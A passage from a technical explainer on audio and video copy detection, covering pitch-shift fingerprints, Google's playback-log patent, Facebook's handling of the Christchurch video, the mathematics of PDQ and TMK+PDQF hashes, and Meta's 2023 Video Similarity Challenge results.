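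| Pitch of the copy | Ordinary fingerprints | Combined reference, ordinary upload | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| 3% higher | 0% | 33% | 50% |
| 6% higher | 0% | 0% | 20% |

The 50% arises because the reference and the upload share two of the four pitches found in either. Relative to the original song, the reference contains pitches of −3%, 0 and +3%, and the upload contains roughly 0, +3% and +6%. For a fixed random ranking, the chance that both produce the same byte equals the shared fraction, as in the video signatures of Google's 2007 patent.

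The shifted copy therefore becomes detectable, but with a lower score than an exact copy had before. The match threshold has to be low enough to include that score, which leaves a smaller margin between the threshold and the scores of unrelated songs. Covering a wider range of pitches shrinks that margin further. With seven pitches, an option mentioned in the patent, each would contribute only about a seventh of the bytes, or 14%. The size of the fingerprint and the number of comparisons stay the same.

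The method also does not change the tempo, so the combined fingerprint could help match a sped-up song's frequencies, but the hits would still drift out of alignment.

### Reversing a trick that viewers give away

Granstrom (2020), *Methods, systems, and media for transforming fingerprints to detect unauthorized media content*, is a patent that Google first filed in 2017. It describes a method that aims to reverse the alteration and leaves the fingerprint as it is. Its main example is a film that somebody uploads at half speed, with a note asking viewers to play it at double speed. The fingerprint of the slow version doesn't match the reference, but viewers restore the film by speeding it up, and the platform's playback logs record the speed change.

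The process begins when somebody notices the trick. A staff member, for instance, can type a description of it or supply a link to an example. If given a link, the program works out the pattern from how people watch the video or from instructions in the video's description. The program then writes a database query, such as one that finds every video viewers play at double speed from beginning to end. The query can also specify an upload period and a minimum number of views, such as 100.

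The program next pairs the query with a transform that reverses the alteration, here by doubling the speed. It may check that the query returns enough videos to be worth pursuing, for example at least 15. It then runs the query on the playback logs, applies the transform to the videos it finds, fingerprints the results and compares them with the reference library. A match can lead to a manual review, a block or a notice to the uploader. The program marks videos that don't match as cleared, so that a later query with the same transform can skip them.

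The platform might repeat queries weekly if they find many copies and monthly if they find fewer. It can drop queries that find hardly any. Because the process doesn't depend on the scan at upload, it can also find old videos that used a trick nobody knew about at the time.

The patent also mentions signals other than speed. Viewers of a 360-degree video can normally look in any direction, so if they all look at the same spot throughout, someone may have placed an ordinary film there. Other signals are cropping in the player, the web page that sent viewers to the video, and the points at which they stop watching. All these signals depend on viewers doing something unusual, so a mirrored film that people watch as it is, or a song they enjoy 8% fast, would not produce them.

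### What Audible Magic offers for heavily altered songs

Audible Magic sells two levels of tolerance for altered songs. It says its standard matching easily handles pitch and tempo changes "in the range of a few percent", and that customers use a service called Broad Spectrum for larger changes. The company says Broad Spectrum can identify alterations far beyond those it sees in practice. It also says that a significant number of songs on upload platforms differ from the original by 20% or more, and that about four times as many of these are sped up as slowed down.

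If that is right, handling pitch shifts of 3% solves only part of the problem. A 20% increase in speed raises the pitch by more than three semitones and shortens a three-minute song to two and a half minutes. That change would be far beyond what Landmark could handle in Porter's test.

In its description of Broad Spectrum, Audible Magic calls the method innovative but doesn't explain how it works or say how many copies it misses and how many false matches it makes. Broad Spectrum might use a fingerprint that barely changes with speed, as Six and Leman's Panako does, or it might test many speeds.

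If Audible Magic sells Broad Spectrum as a separate service, each platform can also decide how tolerant its matching should be. A service full of dance remixes might need a lot of tolerance, while standard matching might be enough for an archive of old radio recordings, where the error is usually a few percent.

### The price of trying many versions

If a matcher compares an upload with N references, and each comparison has an average false-match probability of p, the expected number of false matches is Np. Testing k versions of the upload takes kN comparisons and raises the expected number to kNp, provided that the altered versions are on average as likely as the original to match an unrelated reference.

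This total can count the same reference more than once, because a reference that wrongly matches an upload at one speed may also match it at the next, so the expected number of references that wrongly match is at most kNp. Storing k versions of every reference instead gives the same bound, because the library then holds kN fingerprints.

Suppose a matcher tests two orientations, normal and mirrored, and eleven speeds, from 10% slow to 10% fast in steps of 2%. It has to test 2 × 11 = 22 versions of each upload, including the unaltered original. With ten million references and p = 10⁻⁹, the bound rises from 0.01 false matches per upload to 0.22. For the hypothetical platform with a million uploads a day, the bound rises from 10,000 false matches a day to 220,000.

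The number of versions grows quickly as the designer adds alterations. Pitch and tempo can change separately, so eleven settings of each and two orientations would give 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 versions. A tolerant fingerprint can reduce this number. The 2% steps leave a copy at most 1% away from the nearest tested speed, but the fingerprint must still tolerate that difference, and Landmark recognised just 7% of clips at 1%. A fingerprint that tolerated 3% in either direction could use 6% steps, and the same eleven speeds would cover changes of up to about 33%.

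The platform can keep false matches at the old level by raising the threshold until p is 22 times smaller, or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹. With the invented bell curves from the table of thresholds, the threshold only has to rise from 50 to about 52.4, because the tail of the curve for unrelated pairs falls steeply.

The next table compares several policies under those curves. "Ordinary" copies are altered copies that the fingerprint can already handle, and they score 60 on average. "Hard" copies are mirrored or sped up, and they score no better than unrelated material until the search finds the right version, after which they also average 60.

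| Policy | Threshold | False matches per million uploads, at most | Ordinary copies found | Hard copies found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 50 | 10,000 | 84% | Almost none |
| 22 versions, same threshold | 50 | 220,000 | 84% | 84% |
| 22 versions, stricter threshold for all | 52.4 | 10,000 | 78% | 78% |
| 22 versions, stricter threshold for the 21 extra ones | 50 and 54.1 | 11,000 | 84% | 72% |

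Raising the threshold for every version loses about 6.5% of ordinary copies and gains 78% of hard ones, which is worthwhile if there is at least one hard copy for every twelve ordinary ones. But the last policy looks better. It raises the threshold only for the 21 extra versions and keeps it the same for the original upload. The platform then finds 72% of the hard copies, loses none of the ordinary ones, and makes at most 10% more false matches.

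With real scores, the search would probably miss more copies, because high scores among unrelated pairs are unlikely to become rare as quickly as a bell curve predicts. Suppose the false-match rate fell only tenfold for every five points the threshold rose above 50, instead of several hundredfold as in the invented system. Cutting the rate 22-fold would then require a threshold of about 56.7 for all versions, and the system would find only 63% of either kind of copy.

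Searching over speeds may also make some false matches more likely. Producers often speed up or slow down a sample to fit a new song. Two songs that use the same sample at different speeds might not normally match, but a search over speeds could match them.

### Searching only the suspicious uploads

Granstrom's patent limits false matches and computation by choosing which uploads to search. If a platform tests all k versions for a fraction s of its uploads and only the original for the rest, the bound on false matches per upload becomes Np(1 + s(k − 1)). With 22 versions and 1% of uploads treated as suspicious, the bound is 0.01 × 1.21 = 0.0121. At the original threshold of 50, the platform with a million uploads a day would have at most 12,100 false matches a day. It would compute an average of 1.21 fingerprints per upload, compared with 22 for a full search.

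A query for one known trick takes even less computation, because it needs only one transform. Imagine that 5,000 of the million uploads are films at half speed, and that the query returns 10,000 videos, including 3,000 of those films. Doubling the speed of all million uploads would find about 4,200 films, at the usual rate of 84%, and add up to 10,000 false matches. Doubling the speed of only the 10,000 videos returned by the query would find about 2,500 films and add at most 100 false matches. The platform would find two fifths fewer copies but avoid 99% of the extra false matches. People could also plausibly check the 2,600 matches by hand.

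This trade-off depends entirely on how well the signal picks out copies. If the query had returned only 300 of the films, the platform would have found about 250, no matter how good its fingerprint was. A list of cleared videos can add to the misses, because the platform may add a video before anyone has watched it in the way that would reveal it as a copy, and later queries with the same transform may then skip it.

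Waiting for a signal also delays detection, because the logs contain no data on a video until people have watched it. A minimum of 100 views would exempt every copy with fewer views. The films that Adalytics found were often gone within a day or two, so a weekly query would run too late to catch most of them, though the patent also allows a query to run two minutes after somebody creates it.

Testing extra versions of suspicious videos would also expose innocent uploaders to more false matches. Many people play lectures at double speed, so a search for videos watched that way would return lectures along with pirated films. With one extra version, a lecturer's expected number of false matches rises from at most 0.01 to at most 0.02, which is still small. If the platform ran all 22 versions on every suspicious video, that number would rise to as much as 0.22, even though the platform-wide average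 would barely change.

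## The Christchurch video of 2019 and Meta's picture hashes

A platform that relies on viewers' behaviour to detect copies has to let some people watch them first, but Facebook wanted nobody to watch the video of the Christchurch attack. On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. According to *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), the video had fewer than 200 views during the broadcast and about 4,000 by the time Facebook removed it. By then somebody had posted a link to a copy on the message board 8chan, and Facebook believes the video began to spread more widely from there.

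### 1.5 million copies in a day

Facebook fingerprinted the original video so that its systems would remove similar ones automatically, as Sonderby (2019) explained in *Update on New Zealand*. In the first 24 hours it removed about 1.5 million copies, blocking more than 1.2 million at upload and taking down the other 300,000 or so after people had posted them.

UPI (2019) noted that Facebook had not explained why a fifth of the copies got past the upload check. A few days later, Rosen said it was because the video existed in too many versions. A core group kept uploading copies edited to defeat detection. Many other people unintentionally made matching harder by filming a television or computer with a phone or by recording their screens. Websites also recut the video to attract visitors. Facebook eventually found and blocked more than 800 visually distinct versions.

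The one-fifth figure doesn't measure the share of copies that the matcher missed, because it leaves out copies that nobody found and may include copies posted before Facebook had a fingerprint to compare them with.

Facebook shared the 800 versions with other companies through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had founded in 2017. The companies exchange fingerprints, web addresses and notes on enforcement, according to GIFCT's *Industry Cooperation* (2019). By September the shared database held more than 1,000 fingerprints related to the attack, Wright (2019) reported in *Platform companies unveil details on extremist content*.

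Adding a reference for every new version is much safer than lowering the match threshold. With a false-match probability of 10⁻⁹ per comparison, 800 extra references would add less than one false match per million uploads. But somebody has to find each version before the system can block it. Dividing the 300,000 copies that got through by 800 versions gives an average of about 375 copies uploaded before Facebook found each version, though the true numbers were surely very uneven.

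### What Facebook banned, and why

Facebook also added an experimental audio matcher to find copies whose picture had changed too much for the video matcher but whose soundtrack was the same. Filming a screen at an angle, for example, distorts the picture far more than the sound. But an audio matcher would presumably also flag a report that blurred the picture and kept the sound.

Facebook broadened its rules too. It classed the shootings as a terrorist attack, which meant it allowed no praise or support for them. Because the video was so severe, it also banned the footage even when people shared it to raise awareness or when a news report used only a segment. Mia Garlick, Facebook's policy director for New Zealand, said the company was also removing edited versions that showed no graphic content, out of respect for the people affected and because of local authorities' concerns.

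This caused over-blocking, meaning that an automated filter removed uploads that may have been lawful. Rosen acknowledged that some people had shared the video to condemn the violence, and that the news media faced a difficult balance. News coverage also led to new versions of the video, because people filmed television broadcasts of parts of it and posted the recordings. Facebook did not report how many news items or condemnations it removed.

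The case for accepting this is that a missed copy did much more harm here than a missed copy of a pop song. In *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, a test of Facebook's hashes for the Australian Federal Police, Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) write that police staff also suffer when matching fails, because someone has to view the same material again. They estimate that this happens hundreds of thousands of times a year in Australian law enforcement, and call the estimate conservative.

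Facebook was more cautious about detecting attacks that it had no fingerprint for. Rosen warned that a system for recognising live violence might flag thousands of video-game streams, and reviewers might then overlook a real attack. False alarms can therefore cause missed attacks as well as wrongful removals. A matcher that detects copies of one known video is much less likely to have this problem.

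Other companies did not have to adopt Facebook's ban. GIFCT lets each member decide what to do about a match, and members can flag labels they dispute and items they think don't belong in the database. The database originally covered material from groups on a United Nations sanctions list. In 2019 GIFCT extended it to recordings that attackers make of their own violence, and it later added manifestos and web addresses. By March 2023 the database held fingerprints of about 280,000 distinct images and 90,000 distinct videos, according to GIFCT's *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* (2023).

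### How PDQ turns a picture into 256 bits

Facebook, now part of Meta, did not say which fingerprints it had used on the attack video, but in August 2019 it released the code of two of its matching tools, PDQ for images and TMK+PDQF for videos. Davis and Rosen (2019) wrote in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* that smaller companies could use the tools to find abusive material and share its fingerprints. In October 2026 GIFCT still gave PDQ and TMK as its examples of perceptual hashes, short fingerprints that change little under ordinary processing.

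PDQ first converts the picture to greyscale, blurs it and shrinks it to 64 by 64 pixels, whatever its original shape. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which measures how strongly the picture resembles each of a set of wave patterns. A pattern of horizontal frequency 1 goes from bright on one side to dark on the other, and a pattern of frequency 2 goes from bright to dark and back to bright. PDQ uses frequencies 1 to 16 both horizontally and vertically, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 numbers, called coefficients.

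Finally, PDQ finds the median of the 256 coefficients and writes a 1 for each coefficient above it and a 0 for the rest. Brightening the picture evenly changes none of the bits, because PDQ leaves out frequency 0, which carries the average brightness. Raising the contrast multiplies every coefficient and the median by the same factor, so it doesn't change the bits either, as long as no pixel reaches pure black or white. PDQ also gives each picture a quality score from 0 to 100, so a matcher can ignore nearly blank images.

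To compare two pictures, a matcher counts the bits that differ between their hashes, a number called the Hamming distance. Two unrelated hashes differ in about half their bits, or about 128 of 256. PDQ's developers recommend treating a distance of 30 or less as a match.

McKeown and Buchanan measured these distances in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022), using a million photographs from Flickr. They altered 250,000 of the photographs and compared each altered copy with its original. The table converts their average distances into bits.

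| Comparison | Average distance (of 256 bits) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy JPEG compression | 2 | 2 |
| Enlargement to 150% | 6 | 3 |
| Small watermark | 26 | 13 |
| 5% cropped from every edge | 83 | 14 |
| Black border added | 101 | 15 |
| Mirrored | 127 | 6 |
| Two unrelated photographs | 128 | 8 |

### Why mirroring changes half the bits

The result for mirrored pictures follows from the cosine transform. For one row of 64 pixels with brightness x₀ to x₆₃, the coefficient at frequency k is, apart from a constant factor,

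X(k) = Σ xⱼ cos(πk(2j + 1)/128), summed over j = 0 to 63.

Mirroring swaps the pixel at position j with the one at position 63 − j. This changes the sum in the same way as leaving the pixels in place and replacing 2j + 1 with 128 − (2j + 1), which turns the original angle, θ = πk(2j + 1)/128, into πk − θ. The cosine of the new angle is cos θ when k is even and −cos θ when k is odd, so mirroring reverses the sign of every coefficient with an odd frequency and leaves the even ones unchanged.

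For example, if four pixels in a row have brightness values of 10, 6, 1 and 3, the coefficients at frequencies 1, 2 and 3 are 8.4, 4.2 and −1.9. Mirroring the row to 3, 1, 6 and 10 changes the coefficients to −8.4, 4.2 and 1.9.

In PDQ, eight of the 16 horizontal frequencies are odd, and each occurs with 16 vertical frequencies, so mirroring a picture negates 8 × 16 = 128 coefficients. The median is usually close to zero, so nearly every negated coefficient crosses it and its bit flips. The number of flipped bits is only roughly 128 because a few coefficients near zero don't cross the median, and the median itself can move slightly. McKeown and Buchanan's average of 127 fits this well. The distances also vary less for mirrored pictures than for unrelated ones, as expected if they result mainly from the sign changes rather than from chance.

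A threshold loose enough to catch half of the mirrored copies would also match about half of all unrelated pictures.

But the mirrored hash is completely predictable, because the flipped bits all lie in alternate columns of the 16-by-16 grid. Hamming distance doesn't capture this pattern because it only counts the differing bits. McKeown (2025) investigated how much the positions of differing bits reveal about where an image was changed.

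### Eight hashes from one transform

A matcher can undo mirroring by changing the signs back. The code in MTRNord's *pdq_hasher.go*, a version of PDQ in the programming language Go, shows that the same approach works for every flip and quarter-turn.

| Change to the picture | Change to the coefficients |
|---|---|
| Left–right flip | Negate the odd horizontal frequencies |
| Top–bottom flip | Negate the odd vertical frequencies |
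| Half-turn | Negate where exactly one of the two frequencies is odd |
| Flip across the main diagonal | Swap horizontal and vertical frequencies |
| Flip across the other diagonal | Swap, then negate where exactly one frequency is odd |
| Quarter-turn, either way | Swap, then negate the odd frequencies in one direction |

With the original, this makes eight hashes. Swapping works even for a wide picture, because PDQ has already squeezed it into a square.

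The transform takes about 82,000 multiplications in MTRNord's code, on top of decoding and blurring the picture. The other seven hashes need only sign changes, swaps and a new median for each. A company that receives fingerprints from GIFCT can compute all eight hashes from the upload, so it doesn't need the original pictures.

Looking up eight hashes can increase false matches up to eightfold, but Kazempourradi and colleagues found that it matched flipped and quarter-turned copies without reducing precision. *yume-pdq*, an independent implementation available by May 2025, checks all eight as a normal part of matching and is designed to do so quickly.

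McKeown and Buchanan suggest normalising the picture before hashing it. They cite an older hash, ForBild, which turns each image so that its darkest corner is always in the same place. A matcher then needs only one lookup. But if two corners are almost equally dark, a slight edit could change which one is darkest.

### Why a crop has no such shortcut

Cropping 5% from every edge of an image changes its PDQ hash by an average of 83 bits, compared with 127 for mirroring, but cropping is much harder to undo.

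After a crop, PDQ stretches the remaining picture to fill the 64-by-64 grid. If a picture contains a horizontal wave of frequency 10 and a crop removes 5% from each side, nine tenths of the wave remains, so its frequency becomes 9. The wave also starts a quarter of a cycle later. This puts it out of step with the cosine pattern of frequency 9, which therefore has a weight of zero. The wave appears mainly at frequencies 8 and 10, with weights of about −0.67 and 0.60, and more weakly at 6, 12 and other even frequencies.

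Every new coefficient is therefore a mixture of many old ones. Low frequencies are affected less, because a slow wave barely changes over 5% of the picture. A wave of frequency 1 keeps about 94% of its weight at frequency 1. This is why a lightly cropped picture is still closer to its original than an unrelated picture is.

The 256 coefficients don't contain enough information to compute the hash of a crop. PDQ discarded frequency 17 in the original picture, but this crop shifts it to 15.3, where it affects the hash. To test a crop, a matcher has to go back to the picture and compute a new transform.

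There are also far more crops than flips. If a designer allows for cuts of 0 to 10% on each edge in steps of 2%, each edge has six settings, and the matcher has to test 6⁴ = 1,296 crops. Even then, the real crop may fall between two settings.

Skewing a picture is similar but also mixes the two directions. It shifts each row sideways by a different amount, so a wave that ran straight across the picture now also varies from top to bottom. A small rotation does much the same. In both cases, the mixture depends on the exact angle, and no fixed set of sign changes will reverse it.

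A looser threshold helps with light crops, but not with mirroring. To catch half of the 5% crops, a matcher would have to accept distances of up to 84 bits. If the distances between unrelated pictures followed a bell curve, between four and nine in a hundred million would be that small. Against the 280,000 images in GIFCT's database, this would give one or two false matches per hundred uploads, compared with practically none at the recommended threshold of 30 bits. The real number would probably be higher. In McKeown and Buchanan's 50 million comparisons of supposedly unrelated pictures, the closest pair differed by only ten bits, which would be almost impossible under a bell curve. Near-duplicate photographs in the collection are a likely reason.

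Dalins and colleagues reported better results for crops when they used the extra hashes for flips and turns. The closest hash was then about 57 bits away on average, whatever the size of the crop. They advised caution, because a threshold near 60 would increase false matches. The result is puzzling, since flipping a picture doesn't restore its missing edges. For heavy crops, the ordinary distance is nearly random, and the smallest of eight such distances should be about 116 bits.

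Some edits also make unrelated pictures more alike. McKeown and Buchanan found that when two different photographs had the same black border, their PDQ hashes differed by an average of 123 bits instead of 128. The effect was far larger for Blockhash, another 256-bit hash, where the average fell from 126 to 84. The Christchurch library was built from variants of the attack video, and some copies of the video showed the toolbar of the browser used to record it. A reference made from such a copy could be slightly closer to innocent screen recordings with a similar frame.

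### From pictures to videos

TMK+PDQF extends PDQ to whole videos. Facebook's researchers developed it with academics at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, and Facebook was using it at production scale by August 2019, according to AImageLab's *LAMV is being used at Facebook to detect harmful content* (2019).

The program converts a video to 15 frames a second and computes the 256 coefficients for each frame, but doesn't turn them into bits. It averages each coefficient over the whole video, giving 256 numbers that take up one kilobyte. It also computes averages weighted by sine and cosine waves of different periods. These record when things happen in the video and take up another 256 kilobytes.

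A matcher first compares the short summaries by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers in exact proportion and about 0 for unrelated ones. If the score is at least 0.7, it compares the long summaries, which must also score at least 0.7. Dalins and colleagues found this method very reliable at matching copies with changed format, resolution or compression, but weak against cropping and added footage.

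Mirroring causes the same problem here as in PDQ. It reverses the signs of the odd horizontal frequencies in the average, so if those frequencies make up a share s of the summary's sum of squares, the similarity between the video and its mirror image is 1 − 2s. The copy reaches 0.7 only if s is 15% or less, which requires an almost symmetrical picture. As with PDQ, a matcher can correct for this by reversing those signs in the stored average, without decoding the video again.

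TMK+PDQF works best when two videos have the same length. A later tool, vPDQ, can also find excerpts. According to its documentation, *Python bindings for Facebook VPDQ hash*, vPDQ takes frames at regular intervals, for example one a second, and computes an ordinary PDQ hash for each. It then counts how many frames of each video have a close match in the other. In the documentation's example, two frames match if they differ in at most 31 bits, and the videos match if 80% of the reference's frames have a match.

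vPDQ ignores the order of the frames, which makes it tolerant of some changes in speed. An editor can make a video play about 11% faster by dropping every tenth frame. The other nine are the same pictures as before, and compressing them again changes their hashes by only a few bits. Because vPDQ doesn't use the frames' timing, the drift that disrupts alignment in music matching doesn't arise. The short summary in TMK+PDQF should also survive, since dropping frames evenly hardly changes an average, but the long summary depends on timing.

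This tolerance has limits. If a copy plays at double speed, a matcher that samples one frame a second takes half as many frames from it as from the reference. The reference's other frames match only if the picture barely changes between samples, so in a fast-moving scene the share of its frames that match could fall below 80%. Sampling more often would help. Some editing software also blends neighbouring frames, which creates pictures that were not in the original.

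A platform that matches both picture and sound can use the frames to catch a copy with a sped-up soundtrack, and the sound to catch a copy made by filming a screen.

### Excerpts in the news

vPDQ's settings also determine what happens to news reports. The Christchurch broadcast lasted about 17 minutes, or 1,020 frames at one frame per second. The table shows how three uploads would compare with it if every copied frame matched and no other frame did.

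| Upload | Share of the reference's frames that match | Share of the upload's frames that match |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 100% | 100% |
| 20-second clip on its own | 2% | 100% |
| Two-minute news report containing the clip | 2% | 17% |

With the documentation's example settings, only the full copy would match. To enforce a ban on segments, as Facebook did in 2019, a platform would have to accept a match on 2% of the reference. The news report would then also match, and so might an unrelated video that shared about 20 similar frames.

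A platform that wanted to spare news reports could also require at least half of the upload's frames to match. This would catch the clip and let the report through, but it would also let through a full copy padded with enough other footage. The documentation's example sets no minimum share for the upload, so extra footage does not prevent a match. Neither percentage can distinguish a clip posted to condemn the attack from the same clip posted to praise it.

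## Meta's Video Similarity Challenge of 2023

PDQ applies the same fixed wave patterns to every picture, so a matcher that uses it can handle crops only by accepting looser matches or trying many crops. Meta's researchers have also trained neural networks to produce fingerprints that change little when somebody crops or decorates a picture. From December 2022 to April 2023, Meta ran a public contest to test how well such learned fingerprints could recognise altered videos.

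### Training a network to ignore edits

Meta gave the contestants a baseline built on SSCD, a network that Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2022) introduced in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*. SSCD turns an image into a list of 512 numbers, and a matcher compares two lists by cosine similarity.

The training needs no human labels, because the program makes its own copies. It takes 4,096 images at a time and alters each one twice at random, which gives 8,192 pictures. It may mirror, crop, recolour or blur them, and in the fullest version it also rotates them, adds text or emoji, compresses them, or mixes two images together. Each picture i then has one partner j, the other altered version of the same image, and 8,190 pictures that come from other images. With s for cosine similarity, the loss for the pair is

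loss = −log [ exp(sᵢⱼ/0.05) / Σ exp(sᵢₖ/0.05) ], summed over every picture k except i.

The fraction is the partner's share of the total, and training adjusts the network to raise it. If the partner scores 0.8 and all the other pictures score 0.5, the partner's share is about 5%. If the others drop to 0.1, its share rises to about 99%. Training can therefore reduce the loss by moving the two versions of an image closer together or by moving other images further away. A network whose output changed a lot under mirroring would give many partners low scores, so training reduces that change without anyone working out which signs flip.

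This loss alone can leave the descriptors bunched in part of the available space. A distance that indicates a copy in a sparse region may then be normal for unrelated images in a crowded one, so no single match threshold suits both. SSCD therefore adds an entropy term, which penalises each image by −log d, where d is the distance to the nearest descriptor of a different image. Doubling d from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the penalty as much as doubling it from 0.5 to 1, so the term pushes close neighbours apart more strongly than distant ones.

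Adding the entropy term raised the network's micro-average precision (explained below) on a collection of altered images from 33.0% to 50.4%, more than any other single change. But when Pizzi and colleagues gave the term too much weight, training tended to spread the descriptors evenly rather than keep those of copies close together.

### The same image or the same scene?

Pizzi and colleagues count two images as copies only if they come from the same original picture. If two tourists photograph a cathedral from the same spot, their photographs are not copies, however similar they look. A network for recognising subjects should place them close together, but a copy detector should keep them apart.

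Networks trained with more weight on the entropy term were better at finding copies but worse at sorting images by subject. SimCLR, the general-purpose method SSCD is based on, scored 13.1% on the altered images, compared with 61.5% for SSCD.

SSCD still sometimes matches different photographs of the same landmark. It has learned to ignore text that people add to pictures, which helps it find captioned photographs but also makes it more likely to confuse two unrelated images made up entirely of text. It can also miss a copy that fills only a small part of a collage, because it describes the whole image with one list of numbers.

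### The videos and the two tracks

*The 2023 Video Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (Pizzi, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest built from about 100,000 openly licensed videos. The researchers removed the sound and blurred people to protect privacy, so the contest tested only visual matching.

The final test had 8,015 query videos, representing uploads. Of these, 1,840 (23%) contained at least one segment copied from a reference library of 40,318 videos, and the other 6,175 were distractors with no copied material. A matcher had to find roughly 2,000 true pairs among 323 million possible ones. The organisers also included hand-checked lookalikes, such as two videos of different cyclists at the same place.

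A program usually made a copy by inserting part of a reference video into another video and then applying two to five kinds of alteration. The organisers kept some alterations out of the training videos to test whether the systems could handle unfamiliar ones.

| Alteration | Examples | Absent from the training videos |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Brightness, colour shifts, greyscale | – |
| Overlays | Emoji, text, decorative frames | – |
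| Picture quality | Compression, blending two videos | Noise, pixelation, blur |
| Geometry | Cropping, padding, rotation, flipping, stretching | – |
| Several videos in one frame | Side by side, one above the other | A grid like a video call |
| Time | Changed speed, alternate segments removed | – |
| Re-recording | – | A social-media screenshot, a shaky film of a screen |

In the descriptor track, teams submitted up to one descriptor of at most 512 numbers for each second of video. A server compared the descriptors and scored each pair of videos by the highest similarity between any two frames. In the matching track, teams also had to give the start and end times of the copied segment in both videos. Processing could average no more than ten seconds per query.

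Kucharczyk, in *Meet the winners of the Video Similarity Challenge!*, reports that 404 people signed up and 82 submitted solutions.

### Micro-average precision

The organisers ranked all the predicted pairs in one list, from the most confident to the least. At each position i they calculated the precision P(i), which is the share of pairs so far that are true copies, and the recall R(i), which is the share of all true copies found so far. Recall is the same quantity as sensitivity. The final score adds up the precision at every position where recall increases:

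micro-average precision = Σ P(i) × (R(i) − R(i − 1)).

For example, suppose upload A scores 0.95 against its original, and upload B, a more heavily altered copy, scores 0.60 against its own. Upload A also has one false match. The table shows how the result depends on that false match's score.

| Score of A's false match | Position in the list | Micro-average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Third | 100% |
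| 0.85 | Second | 83% |
| 0.97 | First | 58% |

The metric heavily penalizes a high-scoring false match because that match lowers the precision at every true copy ranked below it. This reflects how a platform uses a match threshold, since any threshold low enough to accept B's copy at 0.60 would also accept A's false match at 0.85.

Ranking each upload's matches separately would hide this problem. Even with the false match at 0.85, the originals of A and B still come first in their own lists, so both lists look perfect. Separate ranking also ignores distractors, which have no true match to rank. When Pizzi and colleagues scored the contest entries this way, the results were about 9 percentage points higher than under micro-average precision, and the baseline gained 22 points. Much of the baseline's weakness therefore came from scores that were not comparable between uploads.

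### What raised the scores

The same three teams led both tracks.

| Team | Descriptor track | Matching track |
|---|---|---|
| WeChat | 87.2% | 91.5% |
| Friendship First | 85.1% | 77.1% |
| LINE | 83.6% | 70.4% |
| Meta's baseline | 60.5% | 44.1% |

All three described individual frames rather than whole videos. Speed changes were among the easiest alterations to match, since a faster copy still contains many of the same frames. Crops, screenshots and frames that combined several videos were the hardest.

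Splitting combined frames raised two teams' scores substantially. The WeChat team looked for straight edges that ran across the whole picture, cut the frame along them and fingerprinted each part separately. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) report in *A Dual-level Detection Method for Video Copy Detection* that this raised the team's score from 85.8% to 90.8% on videos set aside for testing. The LINE team fingerprinted two to five regions of each frame. Zhu, Yokoo and colleagues (2023) report in *3rd Place Solution to Meta AI Video Similarity Challenge* that this raised the team's score on the training videos from 68% to 77% in the descriptor track and from 57% to 74% in the matching track.

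WeChat's large lead in the matching track came mainly from temporal alignment. Its system builds a grid with a row for each second of the query and a column for each second of the reference, and fills each cell with the similarity of the two frames. A copied segment appears as a diagonal line whose slope gives the speed of the copy. As Liu, Ma and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Similarity Alignment Model for Video Copy Segment Matching*, one network first discards unlikely pairs, removing 95% of the candidates without hurting the overall result. A second network cleans up the grid, and a program then fits a line to the remaining points.

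The line can have any slope, so a change of speed does not scatter the evidence as it would if the matcher counted votes for one fixed offset. But the final score falls by 0.1 if the copy runs at double or half speed. The penalty presumably reduces accidental alignments but also lowers confidence in real copies with altered speed.

Wang, Sun and Yang (2023), in *Feature-compatible Progressive Learning for Video Copy Detection*, suspected that their team, Friendship First, did much worse than WeChat in this track because of its alignment method, an older one that the organisers supplied. The team's descriptors scored only two points below WeChat's, which supports this explanation.

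### Correcting for clips that resemble everything

Score normalisation corrects the scores of generic frames, such as those showing a clear blue sky, by comparing each query frame with a background collection that contains no copies of it. In the baseline, the adjusted score is the raw score minus 1.2 times the frame's highest similarity to anything in that collection.

Here is an example with invented scores:

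| Comparison | Raw score | Highest background score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue sky with an unrelated video's sky | 0.85 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| Altered street scene with its original | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Blue sky with its own original | 0.95 | 0.80 | −0.01 |

Before the correction, a threshold low enough to find the street scene would also have accepted the false match between the two skies. After the correction, a threshold of 0.2 accepts the street scene and rejects the false match. But the method lowers the scores of all generic-looking footage, so a real copy of the sky also falls below the threshold, as the last row shows.

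The correction adds almost no computation to the library search. The program appends the amount to subtract, as a negative number, to the query's descriptor, and appends a 1 to every reference descriptor. Multiplying the two descriptors together then also subtracts that amount.

Score normalisation mattered especially for blank frames. SSCD normally scales every descriptor to the same length, so the weak descriptor of a blank frame counts as much as any other. When the baseline used this scaling without score normalisation, it failed completely because blank frames matched each other. It gave its best result when it used both. WeChat and LINE also used score normalisation.

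### A shortcut that missed exact copies

WeChat's descriptor system also included a classifier for detecting edited queries. If it found no edits, the system replaced the query's descriptors with a tiny random one and lowered the query's scores, so that it would match almost nothing. This raised the team's score on its own test videos from 90.8% to 94.9%.

The organisers had tried to discourage this approach by altering half of the training and validation queries. But the copied queries also had clips inserted into them, and a classifier can learn to spot such edits. Pizzi and colleagues said the method exploited bias in the dataset and warned that it would fail on copies whose edits were harder to detect, such as small crops.

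The winning system also recognised none of the 100 exact copies of reference videos that Fojcik and Syga (2025) gave it in *Counteracting temporal attacks in Video Copy Detection*. A platform could catch exact copies with a simple hash such as PDQ, but a lightly cropped film might escape both the hash and the winning system.

LINE also used a classifier of this kind, and another of its improvements relied on the same feature of the data. The system divided each video's descriptors by the average similarity among its frames. The frames of a video with an inserted clip are less alike, so its scores rise more. An average of 0.5 doubles the scores, while an average of 0.8 raises them by only a quarter. This step raised LINE's descriptor score on the training videos from 77% to 85%. On a real platform, it would raise the scores of montages more than those of a continuous recording copied whole.

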